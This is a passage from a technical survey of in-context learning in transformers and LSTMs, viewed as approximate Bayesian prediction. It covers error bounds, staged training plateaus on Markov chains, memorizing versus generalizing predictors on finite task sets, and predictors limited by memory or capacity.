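Here m is the number of features the network computes from each example, d is the number of inputs plus one, and α, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction varies with the examples. The first term is the approximation error, which shrinks as the network computes more features. The other two come from finite training data, and the middle one grows with m because a larger network has more parameters to fit. With the best choice of m, the limit becomes (pN)^(−2α/(d+2α)) + 1/N. For five inputs and α = 1, the exponent is −1/4, so halving the pN term takes 16 times as many examples. Longer prompts cannot fully replace more prompts, because the 1/N term does not depend on p.

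The theorem requires bounded inputs and functions, a smooth Bayesian prediction, and training that converges to the exact minimum of the loss on the sample. It also covers only a simplified transformer with *uniform attention*, which gives every example equal weight, whereas an ordinary transformer computes the weights from the prompt. The simplification loses nothing in principle when the order of the examples is irrelevant, since averaging a predictor over all orders never raises its expected squared error. However, the proof does not extend to the networks that people use, and nobody can calculate ε for a particular network because the constants are unknown.

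Wakayama and Suzuki tested a 12-layer GPT-2-type transformer on the two families above. They varied N from 128 to 8,192 and p from 1 to 15, and the Bayes gap generally fell as either grew. A formula with the theorem's dependence on pN and N explained 91 percent of the variation in the gap, while formulas using N or p alone explained 3 percent or less. This comparison is a fairly weak test, because each single-variable formula omits a quantity they deliberately varied. The length of the test prompts also changed with p, so part of the drop in the gap may come from a change in the prediction problem. Wakayama and Suzuki do not take the fit as evidence that the theorem's exponents are tight.

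After the model had trained on 12.8 million prompts of 15 examples each, its Bayes gap on 1,000 new prompts was below 0.01. This means its predictions typically differed from the Bayesian prediction by less than 0.1. For comparison, outputs in the linear family typically have a magnitude of about 7.

On a harder mixture of three families, the gap between the transformer and the Bayes predictor varied within a prompt. With little noise, the transformer's mean squared error after one example was 19.15, compared with 18.03 for the Bayes predictor. After five examples, the errors were 0.156 and 0.109. The absolute difference shrank from about 1.1 to 0.05, but the relative difference grew from 6 percent to 43 percent. The first few predictions, where even the Bayes predictor has large errors, contribute most of the average error over a prompt, so that average is a poor measure of relative accuracy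 later on.

### Bounds from 2026

Later work extends these guarantees to other settings. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) bounds the excess error in terms of the number of training tasks, the number of examples per task in training, and the number of examples available at test time, which is usually smaller than in training. *Transformers as Bayesian In-Context Experimenters* (2026) shows that, with high probability, a transformer that minimizes the training loss comes within roughly √(P/N) of the lowest risk its architecture allows, where P reflects the size of the network and N is the number of training sequences. For a network of fixed size, halving this bound takes four times as many sequences.

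Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, show how much harder it is to guarantee accuracy on one chosen task than on average. Their transformer takes a dataset and estimates a quantity, such as the average effect of a treatment, along with the estimate's uncertainty. They train it on simulated populations, using a loss that determines only the posterior mean and covariance. If it takes K coefficients to describe a population, the number of simulated datasets needs to grow only slightly faster than K² for accuracy on average over populations. For one fixed population, their guarantee needs a number exponential in K². They also prove that exponentially many datasets are necessary for a guarantee that covers every network whose training loss is close to the minimum.

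As with the ε/w bound, this is because average loss controls errors mainly on datasets that the simulator produces often. Yan and colleagues measure the mismatch between test and training populations with the χ² divergence, which is 1/w − 1 for a single task of weight w and infinite for a single population from a continuous simulator.

This result concerns the worst network with nearly minimal loss, and training may well find a better one. Yan and colleagues tested their network on a benchmark built from the records of 747 children in a trial of early support for premature infants, with outcomes generated by formulas outside their simulator. The network's mean absolute error was 0.055, the lowest of the nine methods compared, even though their theory gave no guarantee for this case.

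## Predictors stopped early in training

A network early in training has a large excess loss, so the bounds above barely constrain its predictions. Many different predictors have the same loss. To tell them apart, researchers save copies of the weights during training and compare each copy's predictions with those of explicit rules. In the following experiments, every training sequence comes from a newly drawn task. This removes one complication, since networks trained on a finite set of tasks can generalize first and memorize later.

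### Uneven progress

Mikulik and colleagues compared copies of their LSTMs saved during training with the Bayesian predictor at each of the 20 steps in a sequence. Predictions became nearly Bayesian earlier in training at some steps than at others, a pattern they call "staggered". They also regularly measured how far the ten networks for each task were from one another and from the Bayesian predictor, and plotted these distances as a two-dimensional map. The networks' paths on the map differed early in training, then approached the Bayesian predictor in much the same way. On these simple tasks, the random initial weights affected the early predictions but had little effect on the final ones.

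Even an untrained LSTM's memory preserves most of the input history, so poor predictions early in training need not come from missing information. The network must still learn to turn that history into probabilities, and how long this takes depends partly on its size. In preliminary runs, the narrowest networks needed more training steps and converged more noisily, although three units per layer would have been enough in principle.

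In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, Rabinowitz (2019) asked whether a meta-trained network learns the parts of a task in the same order as an ordinary network trained on a single task. In one experiment, each task was a matrix that turns one list of numbers into another, with a little noise. Any matrix is a sum of simple components of different strengths. The ordinary network learned strong components first, and took about nine times as long to learn a component one-fiftieth as strong. An LSTM that had already trained on millions of matrices needed roughly a thousandth as many examples to learn a new one, and took only 1.05 times as long to learn the weak component as the strong one. Exact Bayesian inference also learns all components together, so this result agrees with the optimality argument.

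Early in meta-training, LSTMs estimated weak components better than strong ones, the reverse of the order in which an ordinary network learns them. In another experiment, where each task was a curve made of five sine waves, partly trained LSTMs captured the slow waves well before the fast ones, as ordinary networks do. Rabinowitz sees no reason to expect a common pattern, because an ordinary network has to find one matrix or curve, while meta-training has to produce a general method for finding them.

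### Two rules for the history 0101010

Markov chains make it easier to identify what a half-trained network computes, because they have a natural series of simpler rules. A chain with the symbols 0 and 1 has two unknown numbers, the probability that a 1 follows a 0 and the probability that a 0 follows a 1. Suppose each training sequence has its own chain, with both numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

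After the history 0101010, the *frequency rule* applies Laplace's formula to all seven symbols. Three of them are 1s, so it gives a probability of (3 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 4/9 that the next symbol is a 1. The history ends in a 0, so the *transition rule* applies the formula only to the symbols that came right after a 0. There are three of these, all 1s, which gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 4/5.

Each rule is exactly Bayesian for its own class of models. For coins with uniform biases, the Bayes mixture gives the history a probability of 4! 3!/8! = 1/280, and the history followed by a 1 a probability of 4! 4!/9! = 1/630. The ratio is 4/9. For the chains, assume that the first symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The transitions out of 0 and the transitions out of 1 then behave like tosses of two separate coins, so

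ξ(0101010) = ½ × (3! 0!/4!) × (3! 0!/4!) = 1/32

Adding another 1 changes the factor for transitions out of 0 from 1/4 to 1/5. The longer history has a probability of 1/40, which is 4/5 of the shorter history's probability.

The frequency rule is therefore the right inference for someone who is certain that the symbols are independent. But the history is evidence against that model, since it is 8.75 times as probable under the chains as under coins. A Bayesian who began with equal confidence in coins and chains would assign a probability of 0.76 to the next symbol being 1, already close to the transition rule's prediction. The frequency rule cannot shift towards the chains in this way because its prior covers only coins.

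### Plateaus on random chains

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on such chains, mostly with two or three symbols and sequences of length 100. The networks consisted of two attention layers, each of which lets every position take in a weighted average of information from earlier positions. The researchers drew the first symbol from the chain's long-run frequencies, so it gives a little information about the chain. Accounting for this lowers the exact Bayesian probability of a 1 after 0101010 from 0.80 to about 0.78, and the difference shrinks as the history grows.

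The networks first gave all symbols equal probability, then followed the symbol frequencies in the current sequence, and finally followed its transition frequencies. On long two-symbol sequences, the average losses of these three rules are 1, about 0.81 and about 0.69 bits per symbol. The networks' loss dropped quickly to the level of the symbol-frequency rule, stayed near it for a long time, and then dropped again.

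Predictors with the same loss can make different predictions, so Edelman and colleagues also measured how far the network's predictions diverged from those of each rule. On the plateau, they were clearly closer to the frequency rule's. Around the second drop, they moved closer to the transition rule's and further from the frequency rule's. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, but the second drop came at different times. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, the network went through an extra stage in which it used only the previous symbol. A one-layer transformer stayed at the frequency rule even after eight times as much training, so its plateau reflected a lack of capacity.

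### Why the plateau lasts

The transition rule needs both layers. The first layer labels each position with the symbol before it. The second layer finds the positions whose label matches the current symbol and averages the symbols there. This circuit is called an *induction head*. In 0101010, the current symbol is 0, and the three matching positions all hold 1.

Neither layer can do this alone, which is one cause of the delay. Edelman and colleagues calculated the first steps of gradient descent in a simplified linear model with uniform initial weights. The first step moves the second layer toward matching identical symbols, but does not move the first layer toward anything useful. The gradient moves the first layer toward looking back one position only after the second layer is partly in place. However, the simplified model spent little or no time on the frequency plateau, and the researchers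 acknowledge that the evidence for this order is less clear in full transformers.

The frequency rule also seems to slow learning. If a chain is as likely to stay at 0 as to stay at 1, each symbol makes up half of a long sequence, and the frequency rule is no better than a uniform guess. Transformers trained on data with little frequency signal learned much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains.

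Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, give a more general explanation that covers any number of symbols and longer dependencies. The gradient of the expected loss is the average of a product of two factors, the error in the predicted probabilities and the sensitivity of the prediction to a small change in the weights. In a chain that usually alternates between 0 and 1, the frequency rule makes the probability of a 1 too low after a 0 and too high after a 1. If every small change in the weights shifts the predictions after 0 and after 1 equally, these errors cancel in the average and the gradient is zero, even though a better rule exists.

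Varre and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified two-layer transformer, at weight settings that make it use only some of the relevant symbols. They call these settings "near-stationary" because the gradient vanishes only as the sequence length and the scale of the weights go to infinity. They also trained the network on sequences of 32 symbols in which each symbol depended on the previous two. At first, two attention heads (units that each compute their own weighted average) spread their attention evenly over the past symbols. On a later plateau, both attended to the previous symbol, and finally one moved to the symbol two places back. The theorem explains why training slows near a simpler rule, but not how training moves past it. They attribute that to the curvature of the loss or to random noise, which they did not analyse.

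### How far the Bayesian reading goes

On the frequency plateau, a network predicts roughly like a Bayesian who assumes that every sequence comes from tosses of a coin. Feder and Urbanke found a similar resemblance on their 16-symbol source, where each symbol stands for a hidden pair of values. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had extra losses of 0.143 and 0.134 bits per prediction compared with a predictor that knows the source. The extra loss is 0.124 bits for a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs and treats the 16 symbols as one ordinary chain. It is 0.038 bits for the full Bayesian predictor, which the eight-layer transformers nearly matched. Those transformers were both larger and trained for longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stopping early. If the two-layer networks do follow the ordinary-chain rule, their implicit model has less structure than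 the true one but more free probabilities, with 240 compared to a total of 58 for the two hidden chains.

The theorem about near-stationary settings only partly supports the Bayesian reading, because it concerns raw frequencies, without Laplace's extra counts. The raw and Bayesian rules agree on very long sequences, the only ones the theorem covers, but they can differ on short ones. After 0101010, the raw transition frequency gives the next 1 a probability of 3/3 = 1, so its loss is infinite if a 0 follows. Varre and colleagues write that it is unclear which rule transformers learn at finite lengths, even at the end of training. Feder and Urbanke cite a 2026 finding by D'Angelo and colleagues that transformers can implement the extra counts by using a marker at the start of the sequence.

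The frequency rule also differs from the best prediction based on the symbol counts alone. Suppose someone knows that the sequences come from random chains, with either first symbol equally likely, but sees only that the history contains four 0s and three 1s. Averaging over the 35 possible orders gives a probability of exactly 1/2 that the next symbol is a 1, while the frequency rule gives 4/9. On short histories, then, a network with the wrong model would make different predictions from a network that has the right model but discards the order. A low average divergence from the frequency rule does not show which of the two describes a network on the plateau.

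Between plateaus, the network matches neither rule. Its predictions could still be Bayesian under a prior that covers both coins and chains, or they could be a fixed weighted average of the two rules. These possibilities can agree on a short sequence and differ on a longer one. If a network halfway through the drop gives the next 1 a probability of 0.6 after 0101010, a Bayesian with about 8 percent prior confidence in chains would agree with it. After 21 alternating symbols, however, the evidence favours chains by about 32,000 to 1, and the Bayesian's probability rises to 0.92, while the fixed average gives 0.67. Edelman and colleagues report divergences only at the last position, averaged over sequences, so their results cannot distinguish the two possibilities. They did find one feature that belongs to neither rule. Shortly before the second drop, the first layer gave extra weight to positions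 an odd number of steps back, such as three, although only the previous symbol is useful.

The half-trained networks of Rabinowitz look less like Bayesian inference under a simpler model. They estimate weak components better than strong ones. A Bayesian who expects the matrix entries to be smaller than they are, with the same Gaussian prior for each entry, underestimates all components by the same proportion on average, so no prior of this kind reproduces that pattern. Some other prior might, but Rabinowitz did not test any. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes behaviour that looks even less like such inference. Shallow transformers learning procedures such as moving sums tended to output the same symbol repeatedly, and this tendency grew early in training and faded as performance improved. These procedures have a single correct answer, so learning them is only loosely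 comparable to predicting an unknown source.

The optimality proof identifies only the minimum, so it does not determine which simpler model comes first, even where each plateau has a Bayesian description. When each symbol depends on the previous two through a random table, the symbol two places back is as informative as the previous one. Varre and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a rule using only the symbol two places back is also near-stationary. Yet in their experiment both attention heads learned to use the previous symbol first, so something other than informativeness set the order. A gradient calculation by Edelman and colleagues suggests one candidate, since the first training step in their simplified model strengthens nearby positions more than distant ones. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies staged learning on data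 in which some past positions matter more than others. That difference in importance can explain why training starts with one position, but it is absent from data generated by random tables.

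## Training on a finite set of tasks

Many experiments draw a fixed set of tasks before training and generate fresh training sequences from those tasks throughout. As in the earlier example of eight fixed coins, the predictor that minimizes the loss is then the exact Bayesian predictor for those tasks. It can fail badly on any other task, so a network that stops short of the minimum may do better on new tasks than one that reaches it.

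### Two priors, two predictors

The *memorizing predictor* is the Bayesian predictor whose prior gives equal weight to each training task and none to any other. The *generalizing predictor* instead uses the wider distribution from which the researchers drew those tasks. For coins whose biases are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the generalizing predictor is the add-one rule. If the training set contains only two coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, the memorizing predictor considers only those two biases. On a fair coin, the add-one rule's prediction settles near 0.5, while the memorizing predictor's never settles. After 52 heads and 48 tails, the memorizing predictor favours the 0.8 coin by 256 to 1 and gives heads a probability of 0.798. Eight more tails would make it favour the 0.2 coin just as strongly.

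Much of the research uses linear regression instead. A task is a vector w of D numbers. Each example consists of an input x, also a vector of D numbers, and an output y, which equals w·x plus random noise with variance σ². Given some examples and a new input, both predictors estimate w and multiply the estimate by the new input. For training vectors w₁ to w_M, the memorizing predictor's estimate is a weighted average:

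ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp[−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²/(2σ²)]

The weight pᵢ is the posterior probability of task i. It shrinks quickly as the errors of wᵢ on the examples grow.

The generalizing predictor assumes that each component of w comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Up to a constant, the logarithm of its posterior is −Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)²/(2σ²) − |w|²/2. This posterior is itself a normal distribution, so its mean lies at its peak, where the derivative is zero. Solving for w gives

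ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where each row of X is one input, y lists the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians call this formula *ridge regression*. It is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large weights.

In a one-dimensional case, the noise variance is 0.25 and the two training tasks are w = 0.5 and w = 1.5. If the first example has x = 1 and y = 1.2, the memorizing predictor gives the tasks weights of 0.31 and 0.69, so its estimate of w is 1.19. Ridge regression estimates 1.2/1.25 = 0.96, because its prior pulls the estimate towards zero. After 16 examples with x = 1 and outputs that average 1.2, the memorizing predictor puts nearly all its weight on 1.5, while ridge regression estimates 1.18. If w is really 1.2, more data will not correct the memorizing predictor's estimate.

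For any given examples, the memorizing estimate approaches the ridge estimate as the number of training tasks grows, but slowly. A rough log-loss calculation illustrates this for 8 dimensions, 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. A Bayesian predictor with the normal prior loses on average about 15.4 nats more per sequence than a predictor that knows w. By Hutter's bound, the memorizing predictor loses at most ln M more, which is 10.4 nats for 32,768 tasks. Even with that many tasks, a network that behaves like ridge regression therefore loses about 5 nats or more per sequence relative to the memorizing predictor. The networks described below are mostly trained on squared error, so these figures do not carry over directly, but they suggest that a set of this size is still far from equivalent to the normal distribution.

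### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used these same settings to find out which predictor a trained network resembles. They trained their main network, an eight-layer transformer, for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences in total. They varied the number of training tasks and measured the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and those of each formula, both on training tasks and on new tasks from the normal distribution.

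With up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the memorizing predictor. It did very well on the training tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, the network and the memorizing predictor both approached ridge regression, but the network did so much faster. When tested on vectors halfway between two training vectors, a network trained on 32 tasks did as poorly as the memorizing predictor, while one trained on 32,768 tasks did as well as ridge regression.

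To train on more sequences per task, Raventós and colleagues raised the batch size from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra data moved the network closer to the memorizing predictor. Above the threshold, it surprisingly moved the network closer to ridge regression, on training tasks as well as new ones, even though the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

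A network that cannot distinguish thousands of tasks might behave like the memorizing predictor with blurred task vectors. To test this, the researchers replaced each training vector with a normal distribution around it, choosing the width that gave the best performance on new tasks. At moderate numbers of tasks, the transformer predicted new tasks better than this blurred predictor, so imprecision alone does not explain its success.

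The threshold rose only moderately with the problem's dimension, to roughly 2¹⁵ tasks in 16 dimensions and 2¹⁶ in 32. Weight decay, which penalizes large network weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate. A small four-layer transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Making this small network deeper or wider raised its threshold, but widening the main network had no effect on the threshold.

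### Non-Bayesian with respect to which prior?

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it differs from the Bayesian predictor for the training tasks, but it agrees with Bayesian prediction under another prior, the normal distribution from which those tasks were drawn. The network also had to learn the shape of that prior. When they drew tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, networks above the threshold learned the optimal predictor for that distribution instead of ridge regression.

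The result is consistent with the optimality proof, since these networks are not at the loss minimum. But it shows that one cannot infer a network's implicit prior from the list of tasks in its training data. A network can have a low training loss and still predict as if its prior included many tasks absent from that data.

### Networks that generalize first and memorize later

The same network can match different predictors at different points in training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) describes transformers trained on synthetic data that they could predict either by learning from the context or by storing answers in their weights. The ability to learn from the context often appeared early and later faded.

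Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied this shift by training two-layer transformers on sets of 1 to 32,768 tasks, again with 8 dimensions and 16 examples, but with a noise variance of 0.125. With up to 128 tasks, the fully trained networks behaved approximately like the memorizing predictor. With 362 or more, they behaved like ridge regression, and with 182 or 256 they ended up in between. For sets of 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression during training, then rose to that of the memorizing predictor. Aswadi and colleagues found both the threshold and the later shift in sequences that trained networks generated.

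Carroll and colleagues also compared the outputs of all their networks, at many stages of training, on the same 512 sequences, and found the two directions in which these outputs varied most. The second direction corresponded to the difference between the memorizing predictor and ridge regression, although neither formula was used to calculate it. Networks trained on few tasks moved straight to the memorizing predictor. With more tasks, their paths bent further towards ridge regression on the way. The two directions account for only 27.5 percent of the variation in outputs.

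This threshold is roughly a hundred times lower than the one Raventós and colleagues found, so 8-dimensional regression has no single threshold. The two studies used different networks, noise and training schedules. They also defined the threshold differently, Carroll and colleagues by where networks ended up and Raventós and colleagues by the effect of more data.

To explain why generalization comes first, Carroll and colleagues turn to singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that applies to neural networks. It concerns a posterior over the network's weights, not over tasks. After n training samples, the posterior favours the solution with the lower value of

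nL + λ ln n

where L is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity, roughly as an effective number of parameters. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple solution can lead at first and lose later to a more accurate one. Suppose the memorizing solution has a loss lower by 0.01 nats per sample and a λ higher by 50. The balance tips in its favour after about 54,500 samples. If a larger set of tasks reduced its advantage in loss to 0.001 nats, the switch would come after about 671,000.

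The researchers estimated λ for their trained networks. For small sets of tasks, λ increased with the number of tasks, and it passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where networks began to generalize before memorizing, as the explanation requires. Above 32 tasks it unexpectedly levelled off, perhaps because those networks only partly implemented the memorizing predictor. A more basic problem is that the formula describes Bayesian inference over weights, while the networks learned by gradient descent. The formula also implies that networks always end up memorizing, but Carroll and colleagues did not observe this in networks trained on 362 or more tasks.

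### Predicting the mixture of the two predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used a similar trade-off between loss and complexity to derive a formula for the network's actual predictions. They tested it on three families of tasks, including linear regression and "balls and urns". In balls and urns, each task is an urn with several types of ball in unknown proportions, and the network predicts the next ball. This is the coin problem with more than two outcomes, and the generalizing predictor again adds one to each count.

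The third family is classification. Each task is an item with a label of 0 or 1. Each sequence shows noisy copies of items with their labels, then another noisy copy of one of those items without its label, which the network has to predict. The memorizing predictor ignores the earlier part of the sequence and compares the last item with all the items used in training. The generalizing predictor compares the last item with those earlier in the sequence and predicts from the labels of the likely matches.

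Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on 4 to 4,096 tasks, for 100,000 steps in the main experiments. In all three families, the networks mostly behaved like one of the two predictors. For the cases in between, the researchers propose a weighted average:

prediction = p × memorizing prediction + (1 − p) × generalizing prediction

The weight p is the posterior probability that an idealized learner would give to the memorizing predictor after the same training. After N training steps, its log-odds are

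ln[p/(1 − p)] = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

Here ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks, and ΔC is its extra complexity. An ideal Bayesian learner would gain ΔL of evidence from every sequence, so its evidence would grow in proportion to N. Networks learn less efficiently. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the gap between the training loss and its final value shrinks as a power law, A/N^α. Summing this gap over N steps gives a total roughly proportional to N^(1−α), which they use as the effective amount of data. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 times as many steps would bring only 10 times as much evidence.

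The complexity term comes from an assumption about the prior. Each predictor starts with a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where K is the length of the shortest program that computes it, so

ΔC = ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

No algorithm can compute K exactly, so the researchers estimated it by compressing each predictor's code and data with four standard compression programs and taking the smallest result. The memorizing predictor needs a table of all the training tasks, so its K grows with their number. The exponent β allows for the difference between a program's length and how hard it is to implement in a transformer.

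Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three parameters, α, β and γ, on 80 percent of a grid of training times and numbers of tasks, and held out the other 20 percent. They report an almost perfect match on both parts. They repeated the procedure for 72 such grids, which differed in task family, context length, dimension and network width. On average, the formula explained 97 percent of the variance in the networks' predictions in linear regression. The mean rank correlation in balls and urns was 0.97, and the mean agreement in classification was 0.92. Wider networks memorized more, and their fitted β was smaller.

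That is a strong result for three parameters, but the test mainly measures interpolation, because the held-out conditions come from the same grid as the fitted ones. In three of the classification grids, the compressed sizes did not reflect how easily the networks memorized a few items, and the researchers multiplied the code size of the generalizing predictor by five to get a good fit. They also fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, although the predictors differ most on new tasks.

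The formula also uses the same p for every sequence, like the earlier fixed average of the coin and chain rules. A Bayesian unsure which prior was right would update p on the current sequence as well as on the training data.

### The time to memorization

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the training time at which the two predictors have equal weight:

N* = [ΔC/(γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

With more tasks, ΔC grows and ΔL shrinks, so the ratio of ΔC to ΔL rises. The exponent on this ratio is greater than 1 when α is between 0 and 1. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio would quadruple the time to memorization. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predict that this time grows faster than the number of tasks.

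They tested this in balls and urns. They trained networks with up to 128 tasks for 100,000 steps, but extended training to 2 million steps for 256 tasks and 10 million for 512. The time to memorization did grow faster than linearly, but the last two networks to shift did so later than the formula predicts. The experiment also relied on a learning rate that declined during training. With a constant learning rate, networks often stopped partway between the two predictors, which the formula does not allow for.

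### A different algorithm, or memorization too slow to see?

According to the formula for N*, every network will eventually memorize if the memorizing predictor has the lower training loss. The threshold would then only mark the number of tasks above which memorization takes longer than researchers are willing to train. Raventós and colleagues instead think it marks a real change in how networks learn.

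They trained their small transformers for 2 million steps, four times as long as before, and the threshold did not move. For most task sets below the threshold, the time at which a network came closest to ridge regression grew as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks. Above 2¹⁰ tasks, networks instead kept approaching ridge regression until training ended. They also compared the networks' weights. Networks trained on many tasks lay in the same low-loss region as a network trained on unlimited tasks, but high-loss barriers separated that network from those trained on fewer than 2¹³ tasks.

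These findings show that the networks differ, but they do not rule out slow memorization. After 2 million steps, a network that will memorize at 20 million could look much like one trained on unlimited tasks. The break in the pattern could also mean that memorization time starts to rise steeply, as Wurgaft and colleagues predict.

Wurgaft and colleagues say they refute the claim of a permanent change. In their linear regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, networks moved closer to both predictors during training, and approached the memorizing one faster. But a network can approach both predictors by moving from outside into the region between them, so this does not show where it would end up. Their experiments also used at most 4,096 tasks, well below the main threshold of Raventós and colleagues, although thresholds from different networks are hard to compare.

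Carroll and colleagues list four possible reasons why networks above a threshold do not go on to memorize, but reach no firm conclusion. The networks may lack capacity, need more training, or have become harder to change, or gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian trade-off. Insufficient training seems a less likely reason, because in their data the networks near the threshold generalized best well before training ended.

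Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence that both sides are partly right. They trained two-layer transformers on fixed sets of Markov chains with ten symbols and found two thresholds, one of them at about 94 chains. Below that number, networks went from the symbol-frequency rule to memorization without learning the general transition rule. Above it, they first formed an induction head and generalized to new chains.

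The lower threshold depends on which circuit develops first. Slowing the learning of the induction head, without changing what the network could represent, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization by giving the network the identity of the active chain raised it tenfold. At 94 chains, networks that differed only in random seed either generalized early or did not generalize within 50,000 steps.

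Between 94 and about 7,000 chains, networks generalized first and memorized later. The delay before memorization grew in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so it would be 25 times as long for 6,300 chains as for 3,500. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect networks to generalize indefinitely, because the networks cannot reliably store and retrieve that many chains. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, so 7,000 chains contain 630,000 numbers. An estimate based on the share of chains that networks had memorized gave a similar limit. The limit is still an extrapolation, since no finite training run can show that a network will never memorize.

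Their analysis of the networks' internals also shows that the two predictors use different mechanisms, so a network that switches between them changes its algorithm, even when the switch is temporary. A generalizing network uses its induction head, while a memorizing network averages information from the whole sequence into a summary that identifies the chain. When the researchers replaced this summary with one from another chain, the network predicted according to the other chain's transition probabilities.

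In simplified models whose training researchers can analyse mathematically, the general solution comes before specialization. In the model of *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), which learns a mixture of topics, the general solution becomes available after a training time that does not depend on the number of topics, so it comes first whenever there are enough topics. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on test data rises during training with 10 tasks but falls steadily with 100.

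Such models are less useful for deciding whether generalization lasts. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) confirms Lu and colleagues' earlier theoretical result that a simplified transformer switches sharply from memorizing to generalizing as task diversity increases. That transformer uses linear attention, which cannot form the exponential weights in the memorizing predictor's formula. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a model unable to express the memorizing solution cannot show a late shift towards it, so its lasting generalization is no evidence about networks that can express that solution.

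Slow memorization is well established for intermediate numbers of tasks. As the number grows, a network of fixed size must eventually become unable to store them all. It is unclear which of these explains the threshold of Raventós and colleagues. By a rough count, their main transformer has eight times as many weights in its layers as the small one, and its threshold is also about eight times as high, which suggests that limited capacity is the cause. But if so, a wider version of the main transformer should have had a higher threshold, and it did not.

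## Predictors with too little memory or capacity

If no setting of a network's weights yields the posterior predictive, more training cannot make the network Bayes-optimal. If training goes well, the network learns the predictor with the lowest loss among those it can represent.

### The closest available predictor

Let R be the set of predictors that some setting of the weights produces. Since the excess loss is D(ξ‖ρ), the lowest loss in R belongs to the predictor with the smallest divergence:

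ρ* = argmin D(ξ‖ρ) over all ρ in R

This is the *projection* of ξ onto R, by analogy with the point on a plane nearest to a point outside it. If R contains ξ, the projection is ξ itself. Otherwise, ρ* need not update on evidence by Bayes' rule, because the definition requires only closeness to ξ on average.

One limit on a predictor is that its memory can lose information about the history. Suppose a network keeps only a summary s of the history but can output any probability for each summary. It must then make the same prediction after all histories that share a summary. Its expected loss is lowest when that prediction is the average of the Bayesian predictions after those histories, weighted by how often each history occurs. This average is ξ(next symbol | s), the Bayesian prediction given only the summary.

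A network can also keep all the information it needs but be unable to convert it into the right probabilities. For example, suppose a network predicts sequences of three tosses, each from a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly, and its log-odds for heads must equal a constant c times the lead of heads over tails. After one head, the Bayesian probability of 2/3 requires c = ln 2, or 0.69. After two heads, 3/4 requires c = (ln 3)/2, or 0.55. The expected loss is lowest at about c = 0.595, which gives 0.644 after one head, which is too low, and 0.767 after two, which is too high. In sequences this short, the lead determines the Bayesian prediction, so the error comes entirely from converting the lead into a probability.

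### A coin predictor that remembers one toss

Suppose a predictor can store only the latest toss of such a coin. If the first toss is heads, the second is heads with probability 2/3, and the same holds for tails. Because ξ is exchangeable, every pair of neighbouring tosses has the same joint distribution as the first pair. The projection therefore predicts, at every step after the first, that the last symbol will repeat with probability 2/3.

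The one-toss rule loses 0.585 bits when the symbol repeats and 1.585 bits when it changes, an average of 0.918 bits per toss. The Bayesian predictor's loss per toss falls towards 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.721 bits, the average for someone who knows each coin's bias. Over 100 tosses, the one-toss rule loses 91.9 bits and the Bayesian predictor loses 74.9.

The rule never accumulates evidence. After 99 heads, it still gives heads a probability of 2/3, while the add-one rule gives 100/101. After eight heads followed by two tails, it gives heads 1/3, while the add-one rule gives 3/4. The rule is still exact Bayesian inference for someone who sees only the last toss, but this doesn't settle whether some prior would justify it for someone who sees the whole history.

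A longer memory helps, but how the predictor uses it matters too. A predictor that sees only the last ten tosses does best by applying the add-one rule to them, which gives a long-run loss of 0.777 bits per toss. It needs 1,024 states, one for each possible window. A predictor with 990 states could instead count heads and tails exactly for 43 tosses and ignore all later ones, and its long-run loss would be only 0.737 bits per toss. However, this second predictor would soon do badly on coins that switch bias.

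### What a network without memory cannot do

A *memoryless* model's prediction may depend on the time step but not on earlier symbols. Genewein and colleagues prove that no such model can approach the mixture's predictions on every task if two of the tasks give some symbol average probabilities that do not converge to each other over time. Any two coins with different biases meet this condition.

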